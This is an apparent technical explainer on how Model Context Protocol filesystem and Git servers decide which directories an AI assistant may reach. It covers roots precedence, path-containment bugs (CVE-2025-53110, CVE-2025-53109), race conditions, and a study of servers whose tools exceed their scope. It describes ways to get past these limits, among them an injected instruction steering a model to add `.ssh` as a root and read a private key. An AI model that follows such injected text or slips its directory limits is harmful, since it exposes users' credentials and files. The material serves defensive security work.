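According to the registry in Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, the earliest revision that can remove roots is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027. Removal isn't automatic. The core maintainers will decide while preparing a release, and they can keep roots for much longer.

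Official sources conflict on the procedure for removal. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the release candidate, the maintainers wrote that removing any of the three features "will require a separate SEP". Under SEP-2596, removal doesn't need one, because the community already debated it in the deprecation proposal. SEP-2596 is the governing policy, and the registry is consistent with it, so developers shouldn't count on another round of debate. Restoring roots to active status would require a new SEP. The maintainers can shorten the twelve-month wait to as little as ninety days, but only for an active security risk that has a published advisory or known attacks and can't be fixed in place.

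The Model Context Protocol roadmap schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027, which is too early for roots to be removed. That revision will be the first on a six-month cycle, so if the maintainers keep to the schedule, the first revision without roots could appear around the end of September 2027.

Removing roots from a new revision won't disable them in older ones. A client and server that agree to use the November 2025 revision can still exchange the list of roots, as long as both support that revision.

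## How the reference filesystem server uses roots

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol publish several reference servers, which other developers can run or copy as working examples. Ana's editor starts one of these, the filesystem server. It keeps a list of *allowed directories*, and its tools reject any path outside them. If the client supplies at least one valid root, the client's roots replace the whole list, including any directories Ana chose when she configured the server.

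### From startup to the first file

Ana can name directories in the command that starts the server:

```sh
mcp-server-filesystem /home/ana/projects/shop
```

In the source code that Glama hosted in early 2026, the server first converts each argument to an absolute path and resolves symbolic links (directory entries that point to another place on the disk). If any path doesn't exist or isn't a directory, the server exits. A comment in the code suggests that users can list directories they will create later, but this check prevents it. With no arguments, the server prints a usage message and starts with an empty list.

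The editor then connects. Under the November 2025 revision, the client finishes the handshake by sending an `initialized` notification. If the client has declared support for roots, the server then requests them with `roots/list` and validates each one in turn.

Glama also hosts a copy of the validation code from a fork (a separately maintained version of the server). For each root, this code removes `file://` from the start of the address, resolves symbolic links in the rest, and keeps the result if it is an existing directory. Otherwise, it logs a message and skips the root. This excludes some roots that the November 2025 revision permits, such as single files.

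The fork's code also doesn't decode the address. A space in a `file://` address becomes `%20`, so if Ana's project were in `/home/ana/projects/online shop`, the server would look for a directory with `%20` in its name and skip the root when it didn't find one. The server also skips roots if it runs in a container where Ana's usual paths don't exist.

In pseudocode, the logic is:

```text
allowed = command-line directories, with links resolved
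if any of them is not an existing directory: exit

when the client sends "initialized":
    if the client declared roots: update()
    else if allowed is empty: raise an error

when the client sends "roots/list_changed":
    update()

update():
    answer = request roots/list from the client
    if the request failed: log it and return
    valid = the roots in answer that are existing directories
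    if valid is not empty: allowed = valid
    else: log "No valid root directories"
```

The assignment near the end implements the replacement rule. It overwrites the old list of directories as soon as one valid root arrives, without combining or comparing the two lists.

Now the model asks for `checkout.py` by calling `read_text_file`. (The `read_file` tool in the earlier examples still works and runs the same code, but its description marks it as deprecated.) The server runs its path containment check to confirm that the file is inside an allowed directory, then opens the file. Thirteen of the server's fourteen tools take a path, and all thirteen run this check. Ana can have the assistant call the other tool, `list_allowed_directories`, to see which directories are currently allowed.

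While the server waits for the client's roots, it keeps handling tool calls and checks them against the command-line directories. The wait should last only milliseconds on a laptop, but the server can still check the first and second calls of a session against different lists of directories.

### Which list results

The outcome depends on whether Ana named a directory at startup and on what the client returns:

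| Client's roots | Directory named at startup | No directory named |
|---|---|---|
| Not supported | The startup directory | An empty list and an error |
| Supported, but the list is empty | The startup directory | An empty list, with no error |
| Supported, but no root is valid or the request fails | The startup directory | An empty list, with no error |
| At least one valid root | Only the valid roots | The valid roots |

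The right-hand column differs from the documentation. According to *Filesystem MCP Server*, the May 2026 version of the server's README, a server started without command-line directories throws an error if the client doesn't support roots "or provides empty roots". In the source code, the error occurs only if the client doesn't declare support for roots. The error message also mentions empty roots, so the developers probably meant to cover both cases.

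The difference matters little for security because an empty list allows no file access. It could still waste Ana's time, because the server would appear connected and offer all its tools, yet every file request would fail. The version of Cursor that declared roots in April 2025 and then answered "Method not found" would have left a server in this state, unless the user had named a directory at startup. But a server that keeps running can recover if the client later announces a change and supplies a valid root.

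The startup directory given on the command line is therefore a fallback, used only when the client provides no usable roots. This is easy to miss when testing with a client that lacks roots, because the server then always uses that directory.

### When the roots change

If Ana closes `payroll` and keeps `shop` open, the updated list contains only `shop`. It replaces the old list, and the server rejects later calls for files in `payroll`.

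The new list can also affect a call that is already running. The `directory_tree` tool repeats the path check for each subdirectory it enters. If Ana closes `payroll` while the tool is listing it, the next check fails and the call returns an error instead of a partial listing.

But if `payroll` is the only open folder, the assistant can still read the salaries after Ana closes it. The client announces the change and then correctly returns an empty list. The server has no valid directory to replace `payroll` with, so it logs "No valid root directories provided by client" and keeps `payroll`.

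The server also keeps the old list if the client returns an error or if every root in the new list is invalid. For instance, if Ana's editor switched from the `payroll` directory to a single file in `shop`, the server would skip the file and keep allowing access to `payroll`. That access ends only when a valid root replaces the old ones or the server process stops. The first successful update overwrites the startup directories, so the server never returns to them.

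According to the README, the server needs at least one allowed directory to operate, and keeping the old list lets it continue working. This is defensible when a request fails, since a brief fault in the client shouldn't have to interrupt Ana's work. An empty list, however, means that the client has no directories to offer, and the safer response would be to clear the server's list until a new root arrives.

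The code could easily distinguish a failed request from an empty answer, because the two already take different paths through it. mcp-bash, a framework for writing servers as shell scripts, comes closer to making this distinction. According to *MCP Roots Support*, Glama's copy of its documentation, client roots replace the stored list on success, while malformed answers leave the previous roots in place. An empty but well-formed list seems to count as a success, so it would replace the stored list.

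All of this applies to connections under the November 2025 revision and earlier ones. The code relies on the `initialized` notification, server-initiated requests and `list_changed`, none of which exist in the July 2026 revision. Even with the older handshake, the first `roots/list` request may be a problem for some clients, because the server sends it in response to a notification. The Model Context Protocol documentation for the Ruby library ties `roots/list` to client requests, and a client that strictly applied that rule could refuse to answer.

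### The narrow directory that became wide

Ana now wants the assistant to write documentation for the shop without touching the code. She edits the server's configuration so that it starts with only the `docs` directory:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "filesystem": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": [
        "-y",
        "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
        "/home/ana/projects/shop/docs"
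      ]
    }
  }
}
```

Ana's editor has the whole project open, so it declares `/home/ana/projects/shop` as a root. The server starts with `docs` on its list of allowed directories, then requests the roots and adopts `shop`. The assistant can now overwrite `checkout.py`, because the `write_file` tool replaces existing files without warning. It can also read `/home/ana/projects/shop/.env`, where Ana keeps the shop's database password.

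The editor is not required to notify her that this happened. The server logs the number of valid directories it received but not their names, and here that number is one, the same as before.

The first root Claude Code supplies is the directory where Ana starts her session. If she starts it in `/home/ana`, the server's list of allowed directories changes from `docs` to her entire home directory, including `.ssh`. A request for her private key would then pass even a bug-free path check, because the key is inside an allowed directory.

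The server is working as documented. According to the README, client roots "completely replace any server-side Allowed directories when provided", and roots are the recommended method because they let users change directories without restarting the server. But this part of the README is headed "Directory Access Control", and a user who passes a single directory on the command line could reasonably expect the server to be limited to it.

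In April 2026, issue 3929 in the reference servers' repository raised the problem of precedence. Two pull requests (proposed code changes), 3938 and 3970, would make command-line directories take precedence over the client's roots. One version of the fix records at startup whether the user named any directories. If so, the server ignores the client's roots both after the handshake and whenever they change. Otherwise, roots work as before. Under this rule, Ana's server would stay in `docs`.

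The fix would inconvenience users who followed the README's example for VS Code, which passes `${workspaceFolder}`, the folder open in the editor, as a command-line argument. These users have named a directory, perhaps without thinking of it as a limit, so their server would no longer pick up folders they opened later. They would have to remove the argument to get the old behaviour back.

The README still contained the replacement rule in May 2026, a month after the pull requests. This is only weak evidence that the maintainers hadn't adopted a fix, because the version of the fix described above changed the code and its tests but not the README. The protocol's July 2026 revision then deprecated roots, which probably made the dispute less pressing.

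### Who should set the boundary

Ana configured the server and opened the folder for different purposes. She typed the command-line argument to limit that one server. She opened `shop` to edit it, and her editor may send the same root to every server it runs, so opening the project doesn't mean she decided to let a documentation tool rewrite the code.

The current Model Context Protocol specification, revised in July 2026, strengthens the case for keeping restrictions that the user sets on the command line. The reference server builds its access list from roots, but the specification no longer presents roots as access control. If roots are only guidance, they are a poor reason to discard a restriction that the user wrote down. The migration advice in the Model Context Protocol guide for the TypeScript library, which is to put fixed directories in the server's own configuration, also supports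 this view.

The client's list has the advantage of being more recent and easier to see. Ana might have configured the server a year ago and forgotten the command-line argument, but she can see the open folders on her screen.

Ana also may not have written the configuration herself. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can load servers from `.mcp.json`, which a colleague can commit to a shared project. Claude Code waits for the user's approval before connecting to them. But if Ana approves a server without noticing that its argument is `/home/ana`, command-line precedence will give the assistant access to her whole home directory. Under the replacement rule, her editor's root would limit that access to `shop`.

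Either rule can therefore produce the wider of the two lists. A filesystem server called fs-context-mcp avoids this by accepting client roots only if they lie within the directories named at startup, according to Glama's *Configuration Guide*, a copy of the server's documentation. Neither list can then widen the other. If the configuration names `/home/ana` and the client sends `shop`, the server can narrow its list to `shop`. If the configuration names `docs` instead, the server rejects `shop` because it is outside that directory.

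This seems the best design for a server that has to handle both lists. If Ana opens a folder elsewhere on her disk, the server can't access it without a restart, but a limit that changed whenever she opened a folder wouldn't restrict the server much. Users who don't want a fixed limit can leave out the command-line directories, and fs-context-mcp will then use the client's roots. With neither command-line directories nor roots, it starts with no accessible directories, like the reference server.

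The server rust-mcp-filesystem applies the replacement rule only if the user turns on its `--enable-roots` option, which Glama's *CLI Command Options* lists as off by default. Unless Ana turns it on, her client's roots have no effect and the server stays in `docs`. If she does, the client's directories replace hers, as in the reference server. Writing is also off by default, so a mistake about directories would let the server read the exposed files but not change them until she enabled writing. Leaving roots off by default protects users who have never heard of them, but those who enable them for convenience still face the original problem.

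Other developers have kept the replacement rule without such a switch. The NuGet package page for a .NET server, *FieldCure.Mcp.Filesystem 1.1.2*, describes command-line directories as an initial value that roots "override entirely". It calls the server's path checks a "sandbox", though they run in the server's own code and the client can change which directories they allow at any time.

The MCP server for the Dart programming language also lets the model change the boundary. *Enable roots tools always, collapse under one tool (#440)* made the tool for adding and removing roots available in every session. An agent that starts in one workspace can use it to reach other Dart projects, which the developer considers "generally a plus". The risk is small because the server does little that could damage files apart from reformatting code, and users can require approval for each call. The same design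 would be much weaker in a general filesystem server. If Ana had approved all calls in advance, an injected instruction could get the model to add `/home/ana/.ssh` as a root and read the key, and the path check would allow it.

### Finding repositories in the Git server

The maintainers' reference Git server gives a model tools for working with repositories, which are project directories whose history Git records. At first sight, an older version of the server seems to have used roots to find them. A fork's copy of the source on Glama contains a function, `list_repos`, that requests the client's roots, tries to open each one as a Git repository, and adds the valid ones to any repository named on the command line. Combining the two lists would have been another answer to the precedence problem.

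But no tool in that version calls the function. Each tool call includes a `repo_path` argument, and the server opens whatever repository is at that path. If Ana's client had declared only `shop`, the model could still have requested the history of a repository in `payroll`. Anyone who saw only that the server requested roots would have wrongly assumed that it enforced them. According to *PYSEC-2026-1623* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, even the `--repository` command-line option didn't restrict tool calls before version 2025.12.18.

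By November 2026, the maintainers of *mcp-server-git* had decided not to let the client set the server's boundaries. Its README states that the server never requests roots under either the November 2025 or the July 2026 revision. The `--repository` option is now "the only confinement the server offers", and the server refuses calls for repositories outside that limit.

This gives whoever configures the server full control over the limit, but they need to know how the option works. If Ana passes `/home/ana/projects/shop/docs` and `shop` is a single repository, the server moves up to the top of the repository and lets its tools work on all of `shop`. If she leaves the option out, the tools can read and change any repository her account can reach, regardless of which folders are open in her editor.

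## How a server checks that a path lies inside a directory

Ana's filesystem server has to compare the path in every tool call with its allowed directories, whether those come from the command line or from roots. A *path containment check* is the code that decides whether a requested file lies inside a directory. It is harder to write than it looks, because one file can have many paths, and a path can lead somewhere other than its text suggests. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, describes two flaws in the reference server's check that let requests reach files outside the allowed directories.

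### Building a correct check

Suppose Ana's server allows only `/home/ana/projects/shop`. The `shop` directory contains a symbolic link named `assets` that points to `/home/ana/pictures`. When a program opens a path that passes through the link, the operating system resolves the rest of the path from `/home/ana/pictures`, usually without notifying the program.

The server first makes the requested path absolute, so that the path begins at the top of the disk. If the model sends only a relative path, such as `checkout.py`, the server must choose a directory to start from. The code that Beber quotes uses the server process's working directory, which depends on how the host started the server. On one Windows machine, this turned a relative path into one under `C:\Windows\system32`, which the server refused.

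Next, the server resolves any `..` parts, since `/home/ana/projects/shop/../../.ssh/id_ed25519` starts in Ana's project but ends at her private key. The Model Context Protocol's *path_security* page, which documents helper functions in the official Python library, says that `..` matters only as a whole component of the path. Simply searching the text for two dots would also flag a harmless file named `1.0..2.0`.

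Cleaning up the path's text doesn't reveal symbolic links, so the server has to get the path's real location from the operating system. For example, the file at `shop/assets/logo.png` is at `/home/ana/pictures/logo.png`. Another server, fast-filesystem-mcp, skipped this step in version 3.4.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-67364* (2026), its check relied on `path.resolve()`, which doesn't follow symbolic links.

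The server can now compare the result with the allowed directory, one component at a time. The directory `/home/ana/projects/shop` has the components `home`, `ana`, `projects` and `shop`, and a path lies inside it only if the path begins with the same four. `/home/ana/projects/shop-archive` is outside because its fourth component is `shop-archive`, not `shop`.

Files that don't exist yet need separate treatment. If the assistant wants to create `shop/docs/returns.md`, the operating system can't resolve the full path, and `realpath`, the function the reference server uses, returns an error. The server should instead resolve the parent directory, `docs`, and add the new file's name to the result. donliggett explains in *mcp-filesystem* that a server that resolves links only for existing files can create new ones in the wrong place. On Ana's laptop, such a server would create `shop/assets/banner.png`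 in her `pictures` directory.

A link whose target is missing produces the same error as a missing file. If the server then checked only the parent directory, it could write through the link and create a file outside `shop`. So it must also check whether the last name in the path is a link.

The whole check in pseudocode is:

```text
check(requested):
    path = requested, made absolute and without ".."
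    try to resolve all links in path
        if that works: real = the result
        if the file does not exist:
            if path is itself a link: refuse
            real = resolved parent directory + file name
        on any other error: refuse
    for each allowed directory, with its links resolved:
        if real begins with all of its components: return real
    refuse
```

Ana's paths give these results, assuming that the server's working directory is `shop`:

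| Requested path | Absolute, without `..` | Links resolved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `checkout.py` | `/home/ana/projects/shop/checkout.py` | The same | Allowed |
| `/home/ana/projects/shop/../../.ssh/id_ed25519` | `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | The same | Refused |
| `/home/ana/projects/shop/assets/logo.png` | The same | `/home/ana/pictures/logo.png` | Refused |
| `/home/ana/projects/shop-archive/orders.csv` | The same | The same | Refused |
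| `/home/ana/projects/shop/docs/returns.md` (new file) | The same | The same, from the resolved parent | Allowed |

The server refuses `logo.png` even if Ana made the link herself and wants the assistant to use it. To allow it, she can add `/home/ana/pictures` to the allowed directories.

The check returns the resolved path, and the tool must open that path rather than the text the model sent, because the two can lead to different files. For example, removing `assets/..` from the text `shop/assets/../checkout.py` gives `shop/checkout.py`. But if the server passed the original text to Linux, Linux would first follow the symlink `assets` to `/home/ana/pictures`, then go up one level and look for `/home/ana/checkout.py`.

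### The sibling directory (CVE-2025-53110)

The reference server used to compare paths as plain text. It accepted a request if the requested path started with the path of an allowed directory. By that test, `/home/ana/projects/shop-archive/orders.csv` lies inside `/home/ana/projects/shop`.

This flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the CVE catalog of publicly known security flaws. It could cause harm even without an attacker. People often name directories `shop`, `shop-old` and `shop-backup`, so a model that confused two of them could have overwritten a file in the backup without the server blocking it.

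One fix is to compare whole path components. Another is to accept a path only if it equals the allowed directory or starts with that directory followed by a slash. A third-party project whose code Glama hosts takes the second approach, which needs special cases for the top directory of a disk. On Linux that directory is already `/`, so adding a slash would give `//`, which no ordinary path starts with.

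### The error handler (CVE-2025-53109)

The old code did look for symbolic links. It resolved the path, found that the target was outside the allowed directories, and raised an error. But the same block of code also had to deal with new files, and its error handler treated every error as a sign that the file didn't exist yet. Simplified, it worked like this:

```text
try:
    real = path with links resolved
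    if real is outside the allowed directories: raise "access denied"
    return real
on any error:
    parent = parent directory of path, with links resolved
    if parent is outside the allowed directories: raise "access denied"
    return path
```

Suppose `shop/notes.txt` is a link to Ana's private key. The first half correctly raises "access denied", but the handler catches that error too. It then tests the directory that contains the link, `shop`, instead of the one that contains the target, `.ssh`. Since `shop` is allowed, the function returns the link's path. The tool opens it, the operating system follows the link, and the model receives the key.

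The mistake was to handle a missing file and a forbidden file in the same way, when only a missing file is a reason to look at the parent directory.

To combine the two flaws, Beber used a low-privileged account to create a directory whose name began with the allowed directory's name, then put a link inside it. An assistant running for a more privileged user read the link's target. Beber also used the link flaw to run programs, by writing a file that macOS runs automatically at login. In one test, Claude noticed that the directory wasn't on the server's list and commented that this might be a "security vulnerability", but only after the server had opened it.

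The link flaw can be exploited only if a link is already in place. None of the fourteen tools in the source code that Glama hosted in early 2026 can create one, so a model with no other tools couldn't have made the link itself. But downloaded archives can contain links, and an agent that can run shell commands can create them.

### Dates, scores and fixed versions

Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May and released a fix on 1 July.

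The published severity scores for the two flaws range from 7.3 ("high") to 9.6 ("critical") on a scale from 0 to 10. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) gives the prefix flaw 7.3. NVD's *CVE-2025-53109 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows the same score for the link flaw. That score comes from GitHub, and the agency that runs the database hadn't assigned its own. Beber also scored the prefix flaw at 7.3 but put the link flaw at 8.4, in a post that Intruder reproduces. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) give both flaws 9.6, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) gives the link flaw 9.1.

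The scores differ partly because GitHub used version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, whereas GitLab and Tenable used version 3.1. The scorers also made different assumptions, for example about whether a user has to take part in the attack. Beber's ranking seems the most informative, because the prefix flaw exposed only directories with matching names, while the link flaw could expose any file the server's account could open. But it leaves out how much easier the prefix flaw is to trigger by accident.

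The advisories also differ on which older versions are safe. The maintainers' notice, GitHub's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), lists 0.6.3 as patched in one field but 0.6.4 as the version to install in its text. All of them list version 2025.7.1 (sometimes written 2025.7.01) as safe, so users should have that version or a later one.

### Between the check and the opening

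Even a check without bugs is only accurate at the moment it runs. In the source code that Glama hosted, each tool calls the check, gets back a path as text, and then opens the file at that path in a separate step. If another program replaces part of the path with a link after the check but before the tool opens the file, the server opens something it never checked. Programmers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race.

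For Ana, the race matters only if the attacker can't already read her key, as a hostile program running under her account could. Suppose she shares `shop` with her colleague Ben, who can change files there from his own account but can't read `.ssh`. A program run by Ben could swap the `docs` directory for a link at the right moment, and the server would open the file with Ana's permissions. The gap is short, but the program can keep trying. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) gives a similar case, in which a container (an isolated environment for running programs) has access to part of the machine's disk.

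The Model Context Protocol documentation acknowledges that the Python library's `safe_join` function has the same gap. It suggests opening the file with the `O_NOFOLLOW` setting or using the operating system's own means of confining paths. `O_NOFOLLOW` is only a partial remedy because it rejects a link only in the last component of the path. It would not catch the swapped `docs` directory in `docs/returns.md`.

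The better solution is to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, do the checking while it opens the file. The Linux manual's *openat2(2)* page describes a call for this, available since Linux 5.6. Ana's server would use it as follows:

1. At startup, the server opens the `shop` directory and keeps the file descriptor, a number that refers to the open directory itself and not to its name.
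2. For each request, it passes the kernel this descriptor, a relative path such as `docs/returns.md`, and the setting `RESOLVE_BENEATH`.
3. The kernel follows the path one component at a time. If any component leads out of `shop`, it returns an error.
4. Otherwise, it returns a descriptor for the open file, and the server reads or writes through that descriptor without using the path again.

Replacing `docs` with a link to `.ssh` no longer helps Ben. The kernel refuses the request if it reaches the link, and continues in the original directory if it had already passed `docs` before the swap. If a simultaneous change leaves the kernel unable to confirm that a `..` stayed inside the directory, it returns a different error and the server can try again.

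`RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects every link that contains an absolute path, even if the target is inside `shop`, so some projects that work with an ordinary check would produce errors. A stricter setting, `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS`, rejects all links. According to a proposal from the Go developers, macOS has an equivalent.

Go's standard library has included a portable version, `os.Root`, since Go 1.24. It follows links only if they stay inside the directory. Neil notes that it doesn't stop a path from crossing a mount point, where the contents of another disk or directory appear inside the tree, because ordinary users can't normally create mount points. Linux has a separate setting that blocks these crossings.

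These tools can have bugs too. An early release of `os.Root` could open the parent of the permitted directory if a path ended in `../`, a bug the Go developers have since fixed. FreeBSD's first version of the kernel setting had a flaw that made it "effectively insecure", in the Linux manual's words. Still, one shared implementation that specialists maintain is probably safer than a new check in every server.

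The reference filesystem server can't easily adopt this approach because it runs on Node.js, whose file functions don't include the `openat` family of calls. Neil reports that even `os.Root` remains vulnerable to the race when Go programs run on Node.js. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* mentions making the call through an add-on written in another language, but developers would have to compile and maintain the add-on for each operating system.

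### A permitted drive that the server refused

A check can also wrongly reject a path that lies inside an allowed directory. Windows lets users give a shared network folder a drive letter, so `Y:\k8s` and `\\192.168.1.20\nas\k8s` can be two names for the same directory. In 2026, a Claude Desktop user with such a drive added `Y:\k8s` to the allowed directories, and the reference server refused every request for it. The same request worked with the network name.

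At startup, the server had resolved `Y:\k8s` to its network name and stored only that name. It then compared the drive-letter path in each request with the stored name and found no match. The settings window still showed `Y:\k8s`, so the directory appeared to be permitted despite the error message that it wasn't.

The likely cause is that the server compares the paths too early. The code that Beber quotes compares the requested path with the list twice, before and after resolving links. If the current code still does this, the drive-letter path fails the first comparison and never reaches the second. The first comparison refuses outside paths before the server looks them up, which keeps error messages from revealing whether a file exists. But the server relies on the second comparison to keep requests inside the directory, and that comparison works only if the server has put both paths into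 the same form.

Christian-Sidak's *Fix isPathWithinAllowedDirectories for UNC paths on Windows* describes a related bug in which the server turned network names into paths on the `C:` drive and so refused them all. The first user's network name worked, however, so the two accounts may concern different versions. The proposed fix was still waiting for approval in May 2026.

Mistakes like these don't expose files, but they may weaken security if a frustrated user gets around the error by allowing a much larger directory.

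### What a correct check guarantees

If Ana's server checks paths correctly, it will open only files that were inside an allowed directory at the time of the check, even if the model sends a path outside those directories by mistake or because of an injected instruction. With kernel-assisted opening, the file is also guaranteed to be inside an allowed directory when it opens.

This depends on the server checking every path it uses, including those it finds itself. A tool that searches a directory tree may find a link several levels down, after it has checked the starting directory. Openwall (2026) reports a flaw in another filesystem server that let requests escape through a link. It also reports that the reference server checks each entry again in recursive operations.

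However, the reference server doesn't check every path it accesses. In the source code that Glama hosted, `list_directory_with_sizes` checks the directory it lists, then looks up the size of each entry without checking the entry itself. If an entry is a link to Ana's private key, the tool reports the size of the key file, though this reveals very little.

The guarantee also covers only a file's location, so if Ana has copied her key into `shop`, the server may read the copy. It may also read the key through a *hard link* in `shop`, which is a second name for the same file. Both names refer to the file directly, so resolving the path in `shop` does not lead to `.ssh`.

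The check restricts only requests that go through it. The Linux manual describes the `openat2` settings as a way for "trusted programs" to handle untrusted paths, and a check in the server's own code also depends on the program being trusted. The check doesn't run if a library that the server loads opens `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` with an ordinary call.

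## When a server can reach more than its tools are meant to

A path check protects Ana's files only in the tools that use it. Without one, a tool can open any file that her account can if the model sends it the path, even when the tool's description suggests much narrower access. Huang and colleagues call this *filesystem capability laundering*. In their October 2026 study, they define the problem formally and look for it in thousands of MCP servers.

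### Justified files and reachable files

The definition compares two sets of files. The first contains the files a tool has good reason to use, judging by its name, description and schema and by how the user set up the server. The second is the tool's *reach*, the files it can read or change if someone chooses its arguments carefully. Both differ from the set of files the server's process may open, which is usually far larger.

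In the notation of Huang and colleagues, slightly simplified:

```text
E(t, a)    the effects of calling tool t with arguments a
A(t)       the arguments an attacker could get the model to send
Reach(t)   the effects E(t, a) for every a in A(t), taken together
B(t; d)    the effects that the tool's description and deployment d justify

t exceeds its scope if Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)
```

An effect is a file paired with either "read" or "write", so a good reason to read `checkout.py` doesn't justify overwriting it. The last line means the tool's reach contains at least one unjustified effect. The tool exceeds its scope even if nobody has exploited that effect. The deployment `d` covers the server's version, how the host launched it, the intended workspace, and the initial state of the disk.

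Suppose Ana's filesystem server has `/home/ana/projects/shop` as its only allowed directory and checks paths correctly. For `read_text_file`, the three sets contain these files:

| File | Justified | Within the tool's reach | Openable by the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/projects/shop/checkout.py` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The server's own program files | Yes, so that it can run | No | Yes |
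| `/home/ana/projects/payroll/salaries.csv` | No | No | Yes |
| `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | No | No | Yes |
| `/home/ben/notes/todo.txt` | No | No | No |

The tool can reach only what is justified, so it stays within its scope. In versions with the prefix flaw, it could also reach files in `shop-archive`, which took it outside that scope. The process could open the same files with or without the flaw.

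Huang and colleagues accept documented workspace roots as strong evidence of the intended boundary, so naming `shop` as a root can shrink the justified set. Naming the root doesn't limit what the tool can reach unless the server checks paths against it.

The justified set can be hard to determine. For example, Ana started the server in `docs`, and her editor's root replaced it with `shop`. Huang and colleagues also count explicit launch settings as strong evidence, but they don't say whether a launch setting or a root should take precedence. `write_file` exceeds its scope if the boundary is `docs`, even though every check works, but not if the boundary is `shop`. A newer README for the server, copied on the directory page *filesystem*, describes a `--confine-roots` option that avoids this question. When users turn it on, the server allows only the overlap between the command-line directories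 and the roots, which here is `docs`.

The result can also depend on the server's version. The older code kept `payroll` on its list after Ana closed her only open folder, so the server could still access the directory. According to the newer README, the server now refuses every path in this situation until the client supplies a valid root.

Hard links are a more difficult case because a write can pass a correct check and still change a file outside the allowed directory. The package manager pnpm keeps a central store of packages and hard-links their files into each project's `node_modules` directory. If the assistant edits one of these files in `shop`, the content changes under all of the file's names, as the README warns, so the edit may appear in Ana's other projects. Whether `write_file` has exceeded its scope depends on whether the justified set lists paths or the files behind them.

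### From 21,097 listings to 150 confirmed cases

Huang and colleagues built a program called MCP-FSD that collects servers, starts the ones it can run locally, and has a language model sort them by function. A language model also reads the source code to find places where a path from a tool call reaches a file operation without being properly checked. The program then runs some of the suspicious tools to see whether they expose a file.

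| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Listings in nine registries | 21,097 |
| Local open-source servers selected for a startup attempt | 7,222 |
| Servers sorted by function | 4,806 |
| Servers with file abilities but no filesystem label | 787 (16.4% of those sorted) |
| Servers with results from the code scan | 4,292 |
| Servers flagged by the scan | 2,818 (65.7% of those scanned) |
| Findings in the flagged servers | 10,304 |
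| Cases confirmed by running the tool | 150 |

A finding marks a place in the code that seems to need a fix, and some findings can't expose a local file at all, so the results don't show that two thirds of MCP servers are exploitable. A quarter of the flagged repositories produced just over half of the findings. Each of the 150 cases is a tool tested under a particular policy, and one server can have several, so the cases can't be converted into a share of servers. Huang and colleagues don't report how many candidates they ran, so the confirmation rate is unknown.

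About 62% of the scan's findings concerned a check that an attacker might get around, such as a comparison of path prefixes or a list of forbidden strings, and 36% concerned a path with no check. But only 38 of the 150 confirmed cases got past an existing check, and the other 112 apparently had no check to bypass. The difference may be partly because the researchers gave priority to testing tools that could plausibly return a file's contents. Still, the confirmed cases are better evidence of what an attacker can do, and they suggest that many developers haven't written a check.

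The language model's judgments agreed well with human ones where the researchers compared them. When deciding whether a tool's effects went beyond its description, the model wrongly flagged one of 300 hand-labelled tools and missed six. On 297 labelled findings about checks that could be bypassed, it made seven false alarms and missed one. These comparisons test whether the model recognises a pattern in the code, which is easier than showing that someone could use the pattern to get a file.

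Python servers accounted for 54% of the missing checks, while servers for Node.js, which runs JavaScript and TypeScript, had the most defeatable checks in every category. Huang and colleagues attribute the Node.js pattern to the official TypeScript library, which has no built-in function for containing paths, so developers write their own and often get it wrong. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. The official Python library has functions for containing paths, but they help only if developers call them.

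### Three runs for each tool

To test a tool, MCP-FSD first needs to know which files the tool should be able to use, and most servers don't declare this anywhere. A language model drafts a boundary from the launch command, the tool's description and any arguments that look like paths. The program widens the draft to include files that the code evidently needs, such as libraries. It then plants a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it, and runs the tool three times:

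1. **Outside file, no sandbox.** The program requests the fake credential from a server with normal permissions. The credential has to come back in the response, which shows that the tool can expose a file it shouldn't.
2. **Permitted file, with sandbox.** The program requests the harmless file from a server confined to the boundary. The call has to succeed, because a sandbox that blocked everything would be useless.
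3. **Outside file, with sandbox.** The program repeats the request for the credential. This time the credential must be absent, and the server must return either a refusal or some other response that doesn't disclose it.

A language model kept rewording the request for the credential until the request worked or the attempts ran out. A plain path was enough in 144 of the 150 cases. In the other six, the path had to be inside a valid file, such as a Word document or a Terraform configuration. The researchers relied on the exact text of the planted credential as evidence in 136 cases and on other evidence, such as a file that the tool had written, in the remaining 14.

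All 150 cases passed all three runs, and Huang and colleagues conclude that operating-system isolation "reliably enforces least-privilege boundaries". The test can't support this conclusion, because the researchers would have excluded any case in which the sandbox failed to block a request or broke the tool's normal work. To measure a success rate, they would need to start with every tool that exposed the credential in the first run and report how many passed the other two. The study does provide 150 examples, all on macOS with the same sandboxing program, in which one policy stopped a real exploit and still allowed at least one ordinary call. These examples are useful, but a tool that passes with one harmless file may need others that the policy blocks.

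The boundaries are also uncertain, because the researchers didn't measure how accurate they were. The researchers acknowledge that a boundary that is too narrow makes legitimate access look like a flaw, while one that is too wide hides real flaws. Widening the boundary to fit the code adds another risk, because the program could treat a path in the server's code as necessary even if the server has no good reason to use it.

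The sample leans towards servers that are easy to run. The researchers could start 86% of the Python servers they selected, but only 24% of those in Go and 12% of those in Rust. Python and Node.js servers make up 97% of those that remained, and 84% of the successful starts came from a single registry. The sample includes no remote servers.

Other limits probably make the count too low. The test mainly checks for file contents in a response, so it can miss a tool that writes where it shouldn't. In a separate check of one server, mcp-architect, the researchers used a project identifier to create a file outside the storage directory. The study also assumes that the server's code isn't malicious and that an attacker controls only the arguments, so its definition excludes a malicious server that reads Ana's key when it starts, before any tool call.

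Huang and colleagues submitted 13 findings to developers. In 11 of them, the code or configuration indicated the intended limit, for example with a fixed storage directory. The other two were based only on the tool's stated purpose, which is weaker evidence because a name like `read_build_log` doesn't establish where build logs may be.

### Missing scope checks in the Git server

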